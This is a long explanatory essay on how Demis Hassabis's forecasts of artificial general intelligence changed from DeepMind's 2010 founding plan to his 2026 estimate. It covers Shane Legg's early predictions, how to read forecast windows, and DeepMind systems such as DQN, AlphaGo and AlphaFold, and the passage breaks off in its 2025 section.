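# Demis Hassabis's forecasts of artificial general intelligence, from the 20-year plan of 2010 to the 2029–2030 estimate of May 2026

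## What Hassabis is forecasting, and how to read such a forecast

Demis Hassabis is a British AI researcher and a co-founder of Google DeepMind, the main AI laboratory of Google's parent company, Alphabet. In May 2026, while he was still DeepMind's chief executive, he said he expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with the full range of human mental abilities, "around 2030, plus or minus a year", as PCMag reported in *DeepMind CEO* (2026). That estimate matches the 20-year plan with which he founded DeepMind in 2010, which ended in AGI, according to TIME's 2024 profile, *Demis Hassabis*. Sherwood News, however, wrote in *Google DeepMind’s Hassabis* (2026) that he had shortened his prediction significantly.

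### Hassabis and DeepMind

Hassabis came to AI through games and neuroscience. He reached master standard at chess at 13, co-designed the video game *Theme Park* at 17, and later earned a doctorate on memory and imagination at University College London. In 2010 he, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London. They pitched investors a plan to solve intelligence, then use it to solve everything else. Hassabis explained in a talk at Stanford in May 2026 that solving intelligence meant building AGI (transcript in McDowell, 2026).

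Google bought the company in January 2014 for a reported $400 million. For nine years DeepMind worked alongside a second Google AI group, the Brain team. Google merged the two in April 2023, and Hassabis (2023) told staff in *Announcing Google DeepMind* that he would lead the combined unit.

DeepMind made its name with two systems, AlphaGo and AlphaFold. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of the board game Go, in 2016. AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. AlphaFold also has some bearing on his forecasts because, as he remembers it, his team solved the protein problem much sooner than most people expected. He later said at Stanford that when the team took it on, most people thought the data and algorithms were at least 10 or 20 years away.

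In August 2026 Hassabis became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, while continuing to lead Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over day-to-day operations from him. In a note to staff published with Pichai in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Hassabis wrote that he felt AGI was "close at hand". Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, described the change as formalizing Hassabis's earlier shift toward AGI strategy and scientific uses of AI.

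Hassabis is well informed, but he also has a stake in what he forecasts. As the head of a leading laboratory, he sees unreleased models and internal experiments that outsiders don't. He also competes for staff, money and political attention, which are easier to get if AGI seems near. He raised the same worry about his industry at Stanford, where he suggested that the public may be picking up on ulterior motives, such as raising money, behind some of what AI companies say.

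### What he means by AGI

A date for AGI means little without a definition. At the Indian Institute of Science in February 2026, Hassabis defined AGI as "a system that can exhibit all the cognitive capabilities that humans can" (IISc, *Fireside Chat*, 2026). He said this definition had never changed in the 20 to 30 years he had worked on the subject. He ties it to humans because the human brain is the only proof we have that general intelligence is possible.

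The important word is "all", because a system that beats experts at mathematics but cannot plan over long periods does not qualify, however useful it is. Others define AGI differently, some loosely enough that Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, could say in March 2026 that it had already arrived. Huang and Hassabis could therefore differ by years on the date of AGI even if they agreed entirely about what current systems can do.

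Articles that report Hassabis's date often add their own definition of AGI. Business Chief, in *AGI Could Be Ready by 2030, Says Google DeepMind CEO*, defined it as technology that can perform "a range of intellectual tasks" at or above human level. That is a much lower bar than Hassabis's, so a reader who combined his date with the article's definition would attribute to him a forecast he did not make.

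### Horizon and arrival date

People usually state forecasts of this kind as a number of years from now. That number is the horizon. The calendar year it points to is the arrival date, and the sum is simple:

arrival date = date of the forecast + horizon

A forecaster who says "five years away" in 2025 and "four years away" in 2026 has predicted 2030 both times. Someone who says "five years away" in both years sounds consistent but has moved the predicted date from 2030 to 2031. Headlines tend to give the number of years left, and a smaller number can look like news even when the predicted date hasn't changed.

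Round numbers also make it harder to tell whether a forecast has shifted by a year, though they can still show a shift of several years. In June 2025 Fortune (2025) reported that Hassabis saw AGI as possible in the next five to 10 years, or between 2030 and 2035. The same words a year later would have meant 2031 to 2036, but that would not be a good reason to conclude that he had changed his mind, since people don't update "five to ten" every few months.

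### A margin, a probability and a vague phrase

"2030, plus or minus a year" gives a central year, 2030, and a forecast window (the span between the earliest and latest arrival dates named) of 2029 to 2031. If 2031 ends without AGI, the forecast will have been wrong.

The phrase doesn't specify how sure Hassabis is that AGI will arrive within the margin. Suppose he thinks it is as likely to come too early for his window as too late. If he is 90 percent sure of the window, he gives a 5 percent chance to AGI arriving after 2031. If he means the margin as one standard deviation, as a physicist often would, he is about 68 percent sure of the window and the chance of a late arrival is 16 percent. If he only means that AGI is as likely to fall inside the window as outside it, the chance is 25 percent. All three readings fit his words, but there is some reason to prefer the looser ones. He was speaking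 in conversation, at Stanford he put a "maybe" in front of the year, and in the same talk he called some of his peers "way too certain" in their pronouncements about AI (though he was talking more about its effect on society than its timing).

A forecast such as "50 percent within five to ten years" can be read in two ways. It could mean a 50 percent chance that AGI arrives between five and ten years from now, with the other 50 percent split between sooner and later. Or it could mean that the chance of AGI having arrived reaches 50 percent at some point in that span. On both readings, the forecaster's median date, by which they think AGI is as likely as not to have arrived, falls within the span. This is true by definition on the second reading. On the first, the chance that AGI arrives before the span starts is at most 50 percent, and the chance that it arrives by the end is at least 50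 percent, so the chance must reach 50 percent somewhere in between. If the forecast was made in 2025, the median is between 2030 and 2035.

A single outcome can't refute a probability. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2035, that won't prove wrong a forecaster who gave it a 50 percent chance, just as a coin landing tails doesn't disprove that it had a 50 percent chance of landing heads. Judging such a forecaster requires many forecasts of different events, and the arrival of AGI is only one event.

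Vague phrases are the hardest to use. In May 2023 Hassabis said that AGI could be "just a few years, maybe within a decade away", as Fortune (2023) reported. If "a few" means at least three, this covers everything from 2026 to 2033, and nearly any later statement would agree with it. Three years later, in the keynote at Google's 2026 developer conference, he said that AGI was "just a few years away". His date slipped by three years if "a few" meant the same number both times, but it didn't slip if he had about seven years in mind in 2023 and about four in 2026. We can't tell which he meant, so the number he gave on stage the next day is more useful than the keynote line, though probably far fewer people heard it.

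### Whose words they are

Small changes of wording can shift a date by a year or more, so it matters whether a phrase is Hassabis's own or a journalist's. Business Chief wrote that he expected AGI "by 2030", then quoted him as saying 2030 plus or minus a year, which allows for 2031. Sherwood News gave his new range as 2029 to 2030, which also leaves out 2031.

After interviewing Hassabis, Axios reported in *DeepMind CEO* that he still broadly expected AGI around 2030 but now saw 2029 as a possibility. The sentence is a paraphrase, and only the reporter's word "now" suggests that his forecast had changed. The margin he had given on stage already included 2029. He may have told Axios something stronger, but the published sentence doesn't show that he did.

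Automated transcripts can make a forecast easy to misread. The one from Stanford gives Hassabis's estimate for AGI as "maybe like 20, 30 plus or minus a year", which could be taken to mean two or three decades. He apparently meant the year 2030, since he had just said "only a few years away", and Business Chief printed it that way when quoting the same sentence.

### How a window can narrow

The width of a forecast window and its midpoint can change independently. A forecaster might say "2025 to 2035" and, some years later, "2029 to 2031". The window has shrunk from ten years to two because the forecaster has become more confident, but its midpoint is still 2030. If the second forecast were "2025 to 2031" instead, the window would also be narrower, but only the late end would have changed, moving the midpoint two years earlier, to 2028. A headline about a narrower window could describe either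 case.

The middle of a window may also differ from the median date, because technology forecasts tend to be lopsided. AGI can't arrive before today, but it could arrive very late if some problem turns out to be hard. Suppose a forecaster gives 15 percent to 2029, 25 percent to 2030, 15 percent to 2031, 20 percent to the two years after that and 25 percent to everything later. The most likely single year is 2030, but the median falls in 2031, because only 40 percent of the probability falls before the end of 2030. Anyone who compares one forecast's most likely year with the next forecast's median may see a delay even if the forecast hasn't changed. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, accused several newspapers of this mistake in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

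The same goes for comparisons between people. In November 2025, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, gave a range of 2030 to 2045, according to Sherwood News. The year 2030 is Sutskever's earliest date but Hassabis's central one, so they disagree by much more than the shared year suggests.

The median date of a forecast also moves later as years pass without AGI, even if the forecaster hears no other news. Suppose that at the end of 2023 someone spreads the probability of AGI's arrival evenly over the next ten years, 10 percent for each year from 2024 to 2033. The median is the end of 2028, five years away. If three years pass without AGI, the remaining seven years are each about 14 percent likely, and the median is the middle of 2030. That is only three and a half years away, but a year and a half later than the original date. A forecaster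 who keeps the same median date for many years has therefore either seen better progress than expected or stopped updating.

The change from Hassabis's June 2025 range to his May 2026 statement can therefore be read in two ways. If he thought the middle of the 2030 to 2035 range, 2032 or 2033, was most likely, his estimate moved two or three years earlier in eleven months. But "five to ten years" may have been a cautious way of saying "2030, or a few years after if things go badly". In that case he mostly dropped the later years, and the date he thought most likely hardly changed. His statements from other years can help decide between these readings.

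## 2010 to 2022: a 20-year plan for AGI

In August 2010 Hassabis gave a talk called "A Systems Neuroscience Approach to Building AGI" at the Singularity Summit, a San Francisco conference for people who expected machine intelligence to overtake human intelligence. DeepMind first appeared in public as a logo on his opening slide. According to Hodson, in *DeepMind and Google*, Hassabis went mainly to get a minute with Peter Thiel, the billionaire who funded the conference. Thiel later invested £1.4 million of the £2 million that DeepMind raised, and Hassabis officially founded the company that November.

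In the talk, Hassabis proposed to build AGI by borrowing the brain's general methods, such as the way it seems to replay experiences during sleep and draw general lessons from them. He had taken his doctorate with this approach in mind. Some researchers had tried to write down the rules of thought, and others had tried to copy the brain's wiring. Hassabis thought the brain too subtle for written rules, and he compared copying its wiring to opening up a computer to find out how Excel works. In an interview before the summit, The Kurzweil Library's *A new blueprint for artificial general intelligence*, he said it would be "crazy to ignore the brain as a blueprint".

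In the Stanford talk that McDowell transcribed, Hassabis recalled that the business plan had only the two steps, solving intelligence and then using it on "everything else", by which he mainly meant the big questions in science and medicine. He said the few British venture capitalists he approached were confused. *Will smart machines out-create us?* (Bell, 2015) reports that he was still giving the same two steps in a lecture in November 2015, when he called DeepMind an "Apollo programme" for AI and admitted that step two might sound far-fetched.

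### Where the 20 years came from

Three accounts describe this as a 20-year plan, all dating from at least 14 years after the founding. A 2024 TIME article mentioned a 20-year plan, but in the journalist's words, not Hassabis's. When Wired interviewed Hassabis in June 2025, the interviewer supplied the number ("I think it was like a 20-year mission"), and Hassabis agreed that DeepMind was on schedule.

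Hassabis gave the fullest account in April 2026, on the podcast 20VC. According to Versolexis's transcript, he said that his co-founder Shane Legg used to write blog posts predicting when AGI would arrive. He said the founders would extrapolate from the growth of computing power and the progress of algorithms, and predicted that AGI "would take around 20 years from when we started out". Asked whether his view had changed over time, he answered "Not really".

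Hassabis said that Legg wrote the blog posts, but he used "we" when describing the 20-year timeline. The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions* attributed the timeline to Legg, reporting that he had predicted 20 years in 2010. Hassabis also said the posts are still online for people to check. Legg's estimates in them are more detailed than a round 20 years, and a little earlier.

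### Legg's forecast

Legg made his forecast before DeepMind existed. On Halloween 2009 he ended a talk to about 50 people in London with a scenario for the early 2020s, which Wood (2009) wrote up two days later in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s*. Legg assumed that by then desktop computers would manage a petaflop (10^15 calculations a second), researchers would have powerful learning algorithms based on deep neural networks, and neuroscientists would understand fairly well how the brain learns from reward. Many groups would be building brain-like AGI designs, and the promising ones would get time on supercomputers a thousand times faster. The nightmare was that nobody would have a practical theory of how to make such a system safe.

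Two months later, Legg (2009) put numbers on this in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*. He wrote that he had predicted roughly human-level AGI in 2025 for ten years, and had now tried to work out his beliefs more systematically. His most likely year was still 2025, but his expected value (the probability-weighted average of all possible years) was 2028, because he gave some probability to the 2030s. He gave a 90 percent probability to the years 2018 to 2036. At the end of 2010 and again at the end of 2011, he kept the same most likely year and average, and described the curve as log-normal, meaning it rises fairly steeply to a peak and then falls slowly.

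These numbers are enough to work out his median date, though we have to assume a starting point for the curve. Counting from the start of 2010, the most likely waiting time is 15 years and the average is 18. For a log-normal curve,

average / most likely value = e^(1.5σ²)

median = most likely value × e^(σ²)

where σ measures how spread out the curve is. A ratio of 18 to 15 gives σ² of about 0.12 and a median of about 17 years, or roughly 2027. On the same curve the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 is a little over 70 percent. So the date that Hassabis now attaches to the plan was on the late side of Legg's forecast, though only by about three years, and "around 20 years" is a fair rounding of 17 or 18.

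Legg based his forecast partly on hardware. He expected the fastest supercomputers to reach 10^18 calculations a second by 2020 and 10^20 before 2030, so he thought computing power was unlikely to hold AGI back any more. The main question was whether anyone could find the right algorithms, and to judge that he relied on neuroscience. Leading experts had told him that they already had a good idea of how the brain learns from reward and would understand it within ten years. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, was "the really tough nut to crack". He doubted that neuroscientists would explain it in time to be useful, but guessed that within ten years machine learning would produce something that could do the cortex's job.

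That last guess was the weakest part of the argument, since Legg offered no trend for algorithms to match his graph of computing power. One reader, Carl Shulman, asked how Legg could be 90 percent sure of an 18-year window if equally clever and well-informed people disagreed. Legg replied that the few people he knew who followed both neuroscience and AGI had similar estimates, but conceded that this was quite likely a selection effect. He answered "Let's hope that he's right" when Shulman named a cognitive scientist, Josh Tenenbaum, who disagreed strongly.

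Legg was in fact well ahead of most of his peers. When an interviewer asked him in 2011 for the years by which he gave human-level AI a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance, assuming no global catastrophe, he said 2018, 2028 and 2050. The last of these is much later than the end of the region he had given in 2009, so he had either become less sure or was answering more casually. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, a guide for an online reading group, lists the median answers from surveys of the same period, some of them fairly informal. Several used the same three probabilities, and two of those make a useful comparison with Legg's answers:

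| Forecast | 10 percent chance by | 50 percent chance by | 90 percent chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg, 2011 | 2018 | 2028 | 2050 |
| Attendees of a 2009 conference on AGI | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |
| Future of Humanity Institute survey, 2011 | 2028 | 2050 | 2150 |

Even the people who went to AGI conferences put the even-odds date 12 years later than Legg did.

The 20-year plan and Legg's blog posts may agree on the date partly because they are about different things. In 2009 Legg wrote of "roughly human level" AGI. He now separates minimal AGI, which can do the cognitive tasks that most people can do, from full AGI, which also covers the highest human achievements, such as new scientific theories. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. If his old forecast was about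 something like minimal AGI, it has hardly moved since 2009. But Hassabis's definition is closer to full AGI, which on Legg's present numbers would come between about 2031 and 2034.

### Learning Pong from pixels

DeepMind's first attempt at step one nearly failed. The team wanted a program that could learn the 1970s video game Pong using only the pixels on the screen and the score. For a period that felt to Hassabis like six months but may have been two, the program lost every game 21–0. The founders were taking no salary, the money was running out, and he began to wonder whether they had started 10 or even 20 years too early. A 20-year delay would have moved the plan's target from 2030 to about 2050. Then the program won a point, possibly by luck, and soon it was winning whole games.

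The system was called a deep Q-network, or DQN. It combined reinforcement learning, in which a program tries things and learns from the rewards, with a neural network that finds patterns in raw images. For each screen s and each possible joystick move a, the network estimates a number Q(s, a), the total future score it can expect after making that move. When it has made the move and seen the result, it shifts its estimate towards

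r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward the program has just received, s′ is the new screen, a′ is any move it could make next, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In words, a move is worth what it earns now plus the value of the best move available afterwards. Over many games, the credit for a point passes back to the movement of the bat that led to it. A program that loses every point gets very little information about which moves were better, which may partly explain why the early months were so bleak. DQN also stored its past experiences and trained on them repeatedly, much like the replay during sleep that Hassabis had described in 2010.

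The team published the work in *Nature* in February 2015, after testing DQN on 49 Atari games. Choi, in *Google AI Learns Classic Arcade Games From Scratch*, reported that DQN reached more than 75 percent of a professional games tester's level on 29 of them and beat the best earlier reinforcement learning programs on 43. The team counted random play as 0 percent, as Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* explained. At 75 percent, DQN's score was therefore three-quarters of the way from a random player's to the tester's.

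This was good evidence that one learning method could master many tasks. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, relied on knowledge that programmers and grandmasters had put into it, and it couldn't have played noughts and crosses. But DQN trained afresh for about two weeks on each game, so what it learned from one game didn't help with the next. It also did badly at games that need careful exploration or long-term planning, because it began by pressing keys at random and seeing what scored. Hassabis told Bloomberg that DQN was not yet building conceptual or abstract knowledge, according to SiliconANGLE's *How Google’s new AI plays video games like a human* (2015).

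The 2011 interviewer asked Legg what milestone would make him expect human-level AI within five years. Legg said he would think it was getting close when a machine could learn a really wide range of games from what it perceived, and "transfer understanding across games". Four years later, DQN did the first but not the second.

### AlphaGo

Go was a harder test because brute calculation isn't enough. A player has around 250 legal moves on a typical turn, so looking four moves ahead means considering almost four billion sequences. Chess programs cope partly by judging positions with rules that experts have written, such as counting the pieces. In Go every piece is worth the same, and even the best players rely on patterns and intuition.

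AlphaGo learned a substitute for that intuition, first from human games and then by playing against itself. One neural network suggested moves worth considering, and another estimated who was winning from the board position. The *AlphaGo tutorial slides* describe the first as reducing the breadth of the search and the second as reducing its depth. For example, if the program considers only five moves at each turn, the four billion sequences shrink to 625, and it can estimate who is winning at the end of each one without playing out the rest of the game.

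In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol by four games to one. Its most famous move was the 37th of the second game, which professional commentators first took for a mistake. About a hundred moves later the stone proved to be in exactly the right place, according to Google DeepMind (2026). Google put the chance of a human playing that move at 1 in 10,000, and gave the same odds for Lee's 78th move in the fourth game, which won him that game. Those odds measure how surprising a move is, and a bad move can be just as surprising. The 37th move impressed people because it was also good, and no human had taught the program to play it.

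Hassabis saw this as the sign he had been waiting for, a program coming up with a new idea, though he added at Stanford that there are higher levels of creativity. Hassabis (2016) wrote at the time, in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, that the win also came about ten years earlier than expected. That is some evidence for the 20-year plan, because it suggests that the experts with longer forecasts had underestimated these methods. It isn't very strong evidence, since Go suits a learning program in ways that few real tasks do: the rules never change, the whole board is visible, every game has a clear winner, and the program can easily play itself millions of times.

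### AlphaFold and Gato

Hassabis started the AlphaFold project as soon as the team got back from Seoul. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape in a fraction of a second. The shape largely determines what the protein does, but working it out by experiment is slow. After about 50 years, biologists had found roughly 150,000 structures, out of some 200 million known proteins.

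At Stanford, Hassabis compared protein folding to Go. The number of possible folds is even larger than the number of possible Go positions, but nature finds the right one quickly, so there should be some pattern that a neural network could learn and use to guide the search. This helps explain why he chose the problem, but the final system works differently. The version that solved the problem in 2020 predicts the positions of the atoms directly from the amino acid sequence and related sequences from other species, rather than searching through folds as AlphaGo searches through moves. It also estimates how reliable each part of its prediction is, which biologists need to know before they build on it. Because it takes only seconds per protein, DeepMind could run it on all 200 million proteins and release the results for free.

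AlphaFold did more for step two of the plan than for step one. It solved a major scientific problem but is nothing like a general intelligence, since it can't play Go or read a sentence. The people who built it transferred ideas from one field to another, which Legg had wanted the machine itself to do. Its success therefore shows how useful specialised AI can be in science, but it is much weaker evidence about when AGI will arrive.

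DeepMind's Gato, a less famous system, is a better check on the original forecast. At the end of 2011 Legg predicted "an impressive proto-AGI" within eight years, a system with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned. By the end of 2019 separate programs could do each of these things, but nobody had combined them. Gato came close in 2022. It was a single network that could play Atari games, caption pictures, hold a simple conversation and stack blocks with a robot arm, but it couldn't hear. So Legg's prediction was about three years early on the one intermediate step he dated, which is quite good for a forecast made when few researchers took AGI seriously.

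### "Many decades away"

Hassabis's public statements about dates during these years were very different from the 20-year plan. In January 2015, Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman wrote in *General Purpose Learning Machines* that some people thought human-level AI might be just around the corner. "It's not," they wrote, adding that it would take "a generation of talented researchers". The next month, when the Atari results came out, Hassabis told Bloomberg that the goal was to build smart, general-purpose machines, "but we're many decades off from doing that". In the same week he told Choi that DeepMind was "many many decades away" from any technology that people needed to worry about.

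He kept to this for at least another year. In his November 2015 lecture he said that human-level general AI was "many decades away". According to Garlock (2016), *Humanity the winner at Deep Mind Challenge Match, Google Chief Says*, he said at the press conference before the Lee Sedol match, "We're many decades away from a real human AI; we're still playing games". In Google's post after AlphaGo's win, AGI was still "a long way" off.

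None of this fits an arrival date of 2030, which was only 14 or 15 years away. "Many decades" has to mean at least three, and three decades from 2015 is 2045. "A generation" is a bit more flexible, but even 20 years would give 2035. When Hassabis said "Not really" in 2026, he was either leaving out a period when he expected AGI much later, or comparing his estimate with a private one he hadn't given the press.

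Decent evidence supports the second explanation. Legg also signed the 2015 essay, even though his last published forecast had an average of 2028. He had said in 2009 that most of the AGI researchers he knew didn't mention AGI in their papers because they feared colleagues would think they were cranks. Once DeepMind was famous, it had a different reason to be careful, because Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking were warning that AI could be dangerous. Hassabis gave several of his "many decades" answers while responding to such fears. Hodson, who interviewed 25 people for a long article on the company, wrote that DeepMind felt it had to be careful not to scare the public with the prospect of AGI.

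But his remark to Bloomberg was about the goal itself and didn't mention danger, and he may simply have meant it. He had watched a program lose at Pong for months, and his best system in early 2015 couldn't apply anything it learned in one game to another. He could reasonably have treated 20 years as the ambition while expecting AGI to take longer. After 2016 he was vaguer. As DeepMind entered its tenth year, Hassabis (2019) wrote in *From unlikely start-up to major scientific organisation* that there was "a long way left to go", without saying how many years that meant.

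Hassabis still seems somewhat more likely to have been deliberately cautious than to have changed his mind, mainly because Legg endorsed the same message. If so, the plan's date may well have stayed near 2030, but for at least a year Hassabis gave the public a timeline decades longer than the one he believed.

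## 2023 to 2025: from "within a decade" to "five to ten years"

On 2 May 2023 Hassabis told a Wall Street Journal conference that "we could be just a few years, maybe within a decade away" from AGI (Bove, 2023, *CEO of Google’s DeepMind says we could be ‘just a few years’*). That range, about 2026 to 2033, was at least ten years earlier than his 2016 estimate of "many decades" had implied.

He based the forecast on recent progress, which he called "pretty incredible". He saw no reason for it to slow down and thought it might even accelerate. In the quotation, he doesn't specify what was a decade away. He had just predicted "very capable, very general systems in the next few years", which could be something less than AGI. Bove took him to mean AGI, probably rightly, but described AGI as software that is aware of what it says and does, and Hassabis's definition doesn't include awareness.

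### What language models changed

Much of that recent progress was in language models. A language model learns to predict the next token of a text, a token being a word or part of a word. If the model gave probability p to the token that actually came next, its penalty is

penalty = −log₂ p

The penalty is 1 bit for a token the model gave an even chance, and 10 bits for one it gave a 1-in-1,024 chance. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to lower the average penalty over a huge amount of text. The penalty is also the space the token would need in a well-compressed file, so a model that predicts Wikipedia well could also compress it well. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Hassabis on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2024, pointed out that Legg's doctoral thesis had proposed compressing Wikipedia as a test for AI.

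The network design that made this work on a large scale is the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017. For each token, a transformer computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It measures how well the current token's query q matches the key k of every token so far, and turns the matches into weights:

weight on token j = e^(q·kⱼ) / (sum of e^(q·kᵢ) over all tokens i so far)

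(Real models also divide each match by a constant.) The network then averages the values, using these weights, and passes the result to its next layer. To guess the word after "Anna put the key in her coat, so at the door she felt in her", the network can put a large weight on "coat", even though eight words follow it. A transformer can process all the tokens of a training passage at once, which made it practical to train on much of the web.

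Hassabis names the success of transformers on language as the one scientific surprise along the way. He told Patel that large models were "almost unreasonably effective for what they are", a phrase he also discussed in Google DeepMind's *Unreasonably Effective AI with Demis Hassabis* (2024). He said the models had clearly formed some kind of concepts and abstractions. Five or more years earlier, he would have guessed that this might take another algorithmic breakthrough, perhaps something closer to how the brain works.

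The models also had some grounding, in that their words were connected to how things behave in the world, even though they had learned about it only from text. DQN had learned about a bat and a ball by moving the bat, but a language model can explain what happens when the bat misses without ever having moved one.

Hassabis offered Patel two possible explanations. Companies train chatbots partly on ratings from people, who live in the real world, so some grounding may come from them. Or language may contain more grounding than linguists had thought. The second explanation probably accounts for more of the grounding, since models contain a great deal of information about the physical world before anyone rates their answers.

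This offered a faster route to AGI. Some researchers at DeepMind were still working on systems that would learn everything from experience, as AlphaGo's successor AlphaZero learned board games. Hassabis told Patel that he saw no theoretical reason why that approach couldn't lead to AGI, but that starting from what people had already put on the web was by far the quickest way. A system that learns by acting needs a simulator or a robot, and a goal that someone can score, whereas a language model can learn from the enormous quantity of existing text by predicting the next word and checking it against the actual one.

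Hassabis called large models a necessary but "probably insufficient" component of AGI, and expected to add planning and search of the kind AlphaGo used. At the time, he was putting about half of DeepMind's effort into making models larger and half into inventing new methods.

It is less clear that the surprise changed the date he had in mind. If DeepMind had planned on 20 years and a hard problem then proved easier than expected, the date should have moved earlier unless something else had gone more slowly. But Hassabis told Patel that DeepMind was on track. He said they could not have predicted all the twists and turns, but the general direction was right. Perhaps a 20-year plan with no known route to its goal has to assume that researchers will find one. On that view, the transformer was one of the discoveries the plan needed, and it arrived more or less on time.

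### From research to a commercial race

Language models also gave companies a reason to want AGI soon. A program that answers questions and drafts emails can find a mass market, while few people would pay for one that plays Atari games. Google had published the transformer, so its competitors could use it too, and they could improve their models by spending more on chips and data. Hassabis told Patel that he would want at most about a tenfold increase in computing power between generations of models, because researchers have to adjust the recipe at each new size. Even at that pace, computing power grows a thousandfold in three generations, which few organisations can afford.

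OpenAI set off the race by releasing ChatGPT in November 2022. A few weeks earlier, Hassabis had told a TIME journalist, "I would advocate not moving fast and breaking things", as Perrigo (2025) recalls in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*. In April 2023, Google merged its two AI groups under him, which Bove described as a way to speed up the company's push toward AGI.

Google also started more slowly than it might have. Hassabis had bet that text alone would not be enough, so Google trained its Gemini models on images, sound and video as well as text from the beginning. He told Albergotti (2025), in *Demis Hassabis on what’s next after his Nobel Prize*, that this is harder because training a model on more of one kind of data can make it worse at another. In April 2025 he conceded to Perrigo that language had gone further on its own than some people expected, "and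 maybe I would have thought possible".

He seems to have had mixed feelings about the AI race. "I'd rather it would have stayed more of a scientific level," he said of AI in Axios' *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis sees "watershed moment" for AI* (2024). "But it's become too popular for that." A few months later, he warned in Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025) that the more AI becomes a race, the harder it is to keep safe.

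The race makes it harder to tell why his public forecasts changed after 2022, because he had new evidence but also less reason to keep quiet. Perrigo recalls that in 2022 people considered it fringe even to acknowledge that AGI was possible. In *Google DeepMind C.E.O. Demis Hassabis on Living in an A.I. Future* (2025), an episode of the New York Times podcast Hard Fork, host Kevin Roose recalled that the subject had been slightly taboo among Google researchers a couple of years earlier. Hassabis replied that human-level AI was "maybe closer than people thought even a couple of years ago".

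He also had commercial reasons to name an early date, but they probably explain less. By April 2025 Sam Altman of OpenAI expected AGI within Donald Trump's presidency, which ends in January 2029, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic thought it could come as early as 2026, according to Perrigo. Hassabis called such forecasts "ultra-short" and suggested that some people had watered down the definition of AGI to raise money. Google pays for DeepMind's research, so he had less need of an early date than the head of a company that depends on investors. If he had believed in something like 2030 all along, the end of the taboo would explain most of the change, but if he had come to expect a longer wait by 2015, he may have returned to the original plan because of language models.

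### 2024: "within the next decade"

Patel asked Hassabis for his timeline and mentioned that Legg had named 2028 as the most likely year. Hassabis wouldn't give a number, saying there were too many unknowns and new ideas could change the date significantly. He said that DeepMind had started as a 20-year project and was on track, and added, "I wouldn't be surprised if we had AGI-like systems within the next decade."

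This statement is cautious, since a person can be unsurprised by something they consider only 30 percent likely, and an "AGI-like" system may fall short of AGI. A decade from February 2024 runs to 2034, four years after the plan's date, so the remark about being on track implies an earlier date than the forecast that followed it. He gave the same two answers on Hard Fork that month, according to Shortform's summary of the episode (2024), and on DeepMind's podcast in August.

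In his October interview with Axios he gave no date, but said of his decades of thinking about AI, "Obviously I didn't know it could be done in my lifetime." He was 34 when he founded DeepMind, so a 20-year plan would have ended when he was in his early fifties. Either he was remembering his youth, before the plan, or he had thought DeepMind might well not achieve it.

By the end of the year he was less confident that progress would simply continue. In Axios' *Gemini 2.0 is the next chapter for Google AI* (11 December 2024), he said there was evidence of diminishing returns across the industry, partly because companies were running out of new text. He also said he had always expected AGI to need "probably two or three more big breakthroughs" on the level of deep reinforcement learning and transformers.

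The number of breakthroughs still needed is hard to convert into a date. The Atari paper appeared in *Nature* in 2015, and the transformer followed in 2017. If breakthroughs kept coming two years apart, three more would take about six years. But if those were the only two of that size in the ten years to the end of 2024, three more at that rate would take about 15 years.

In January 2025 he described the uncertainty to Albergotti as a question of whether AI was on an exponential curve or a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that levels off. A standard sigmoid is

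progress at time t = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

where L is the ceiling, k sets the speed and m is the midpoint, when progress has reached half of L. Long before the midpoint, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters, and the formula is almost the same as L × e^(k(t − m)), an ordinary exponential. A curve with twice the ceiling and a slightly later midpoint looks nearly identical at that stage, so early data can't reveal how high the ceiling is. This weakens the argument he had made in 2023, when he reasoned from a few years of fast progress to more of the same. He still thought that the gains from training larger models justified the investment, but they no longer came as easily as in the early days.

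### 2025: three to five years, then five to ten

Six weeks after the Axios interview about diminishing returns, Hassabis gave his shortest forecast of the period. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis* (Kantrowitz, 2025), he said AGI was probably "a handful of years away". When Kantrowitz asked, "So a couple years till we hit AGI?", Hassabis answered, "I think we're probably three to five years away." The interview appeared in the newsletter Big Technology on 23 January, so the forecast window ran from early 2028 to early 2030, and the 20-year plan's date of 2030 was now at the end of it.

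On 9 February, in Paris for an international AI summit, he said that AGI was "perhaps 5 years or something away", which would be about 2030. Finance Magnates quoted this but also paraphrased it as "within the next five years", which changes a rough estimate into an upper limit.

By mid-March his estimate was longer. At a briefing in DeepMind's London office, he said AGI would emerge in five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035, according to The Decoder. Burleigh (2025) reported the same range in Fortune, but the headline, *Google DeepMind CEO says that humans have just over 5 years*, used only the early end. In April he repeated the range on the CBS programme 60 Minutes, as Market Monitor's *Human-level Artificial Intelligence could arrive within a decade* reported, and in his TIME interview with Perrigo, where he said, "Maybe we're five to 10 years out", and added that an earlier date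 wouldn't surprise him.

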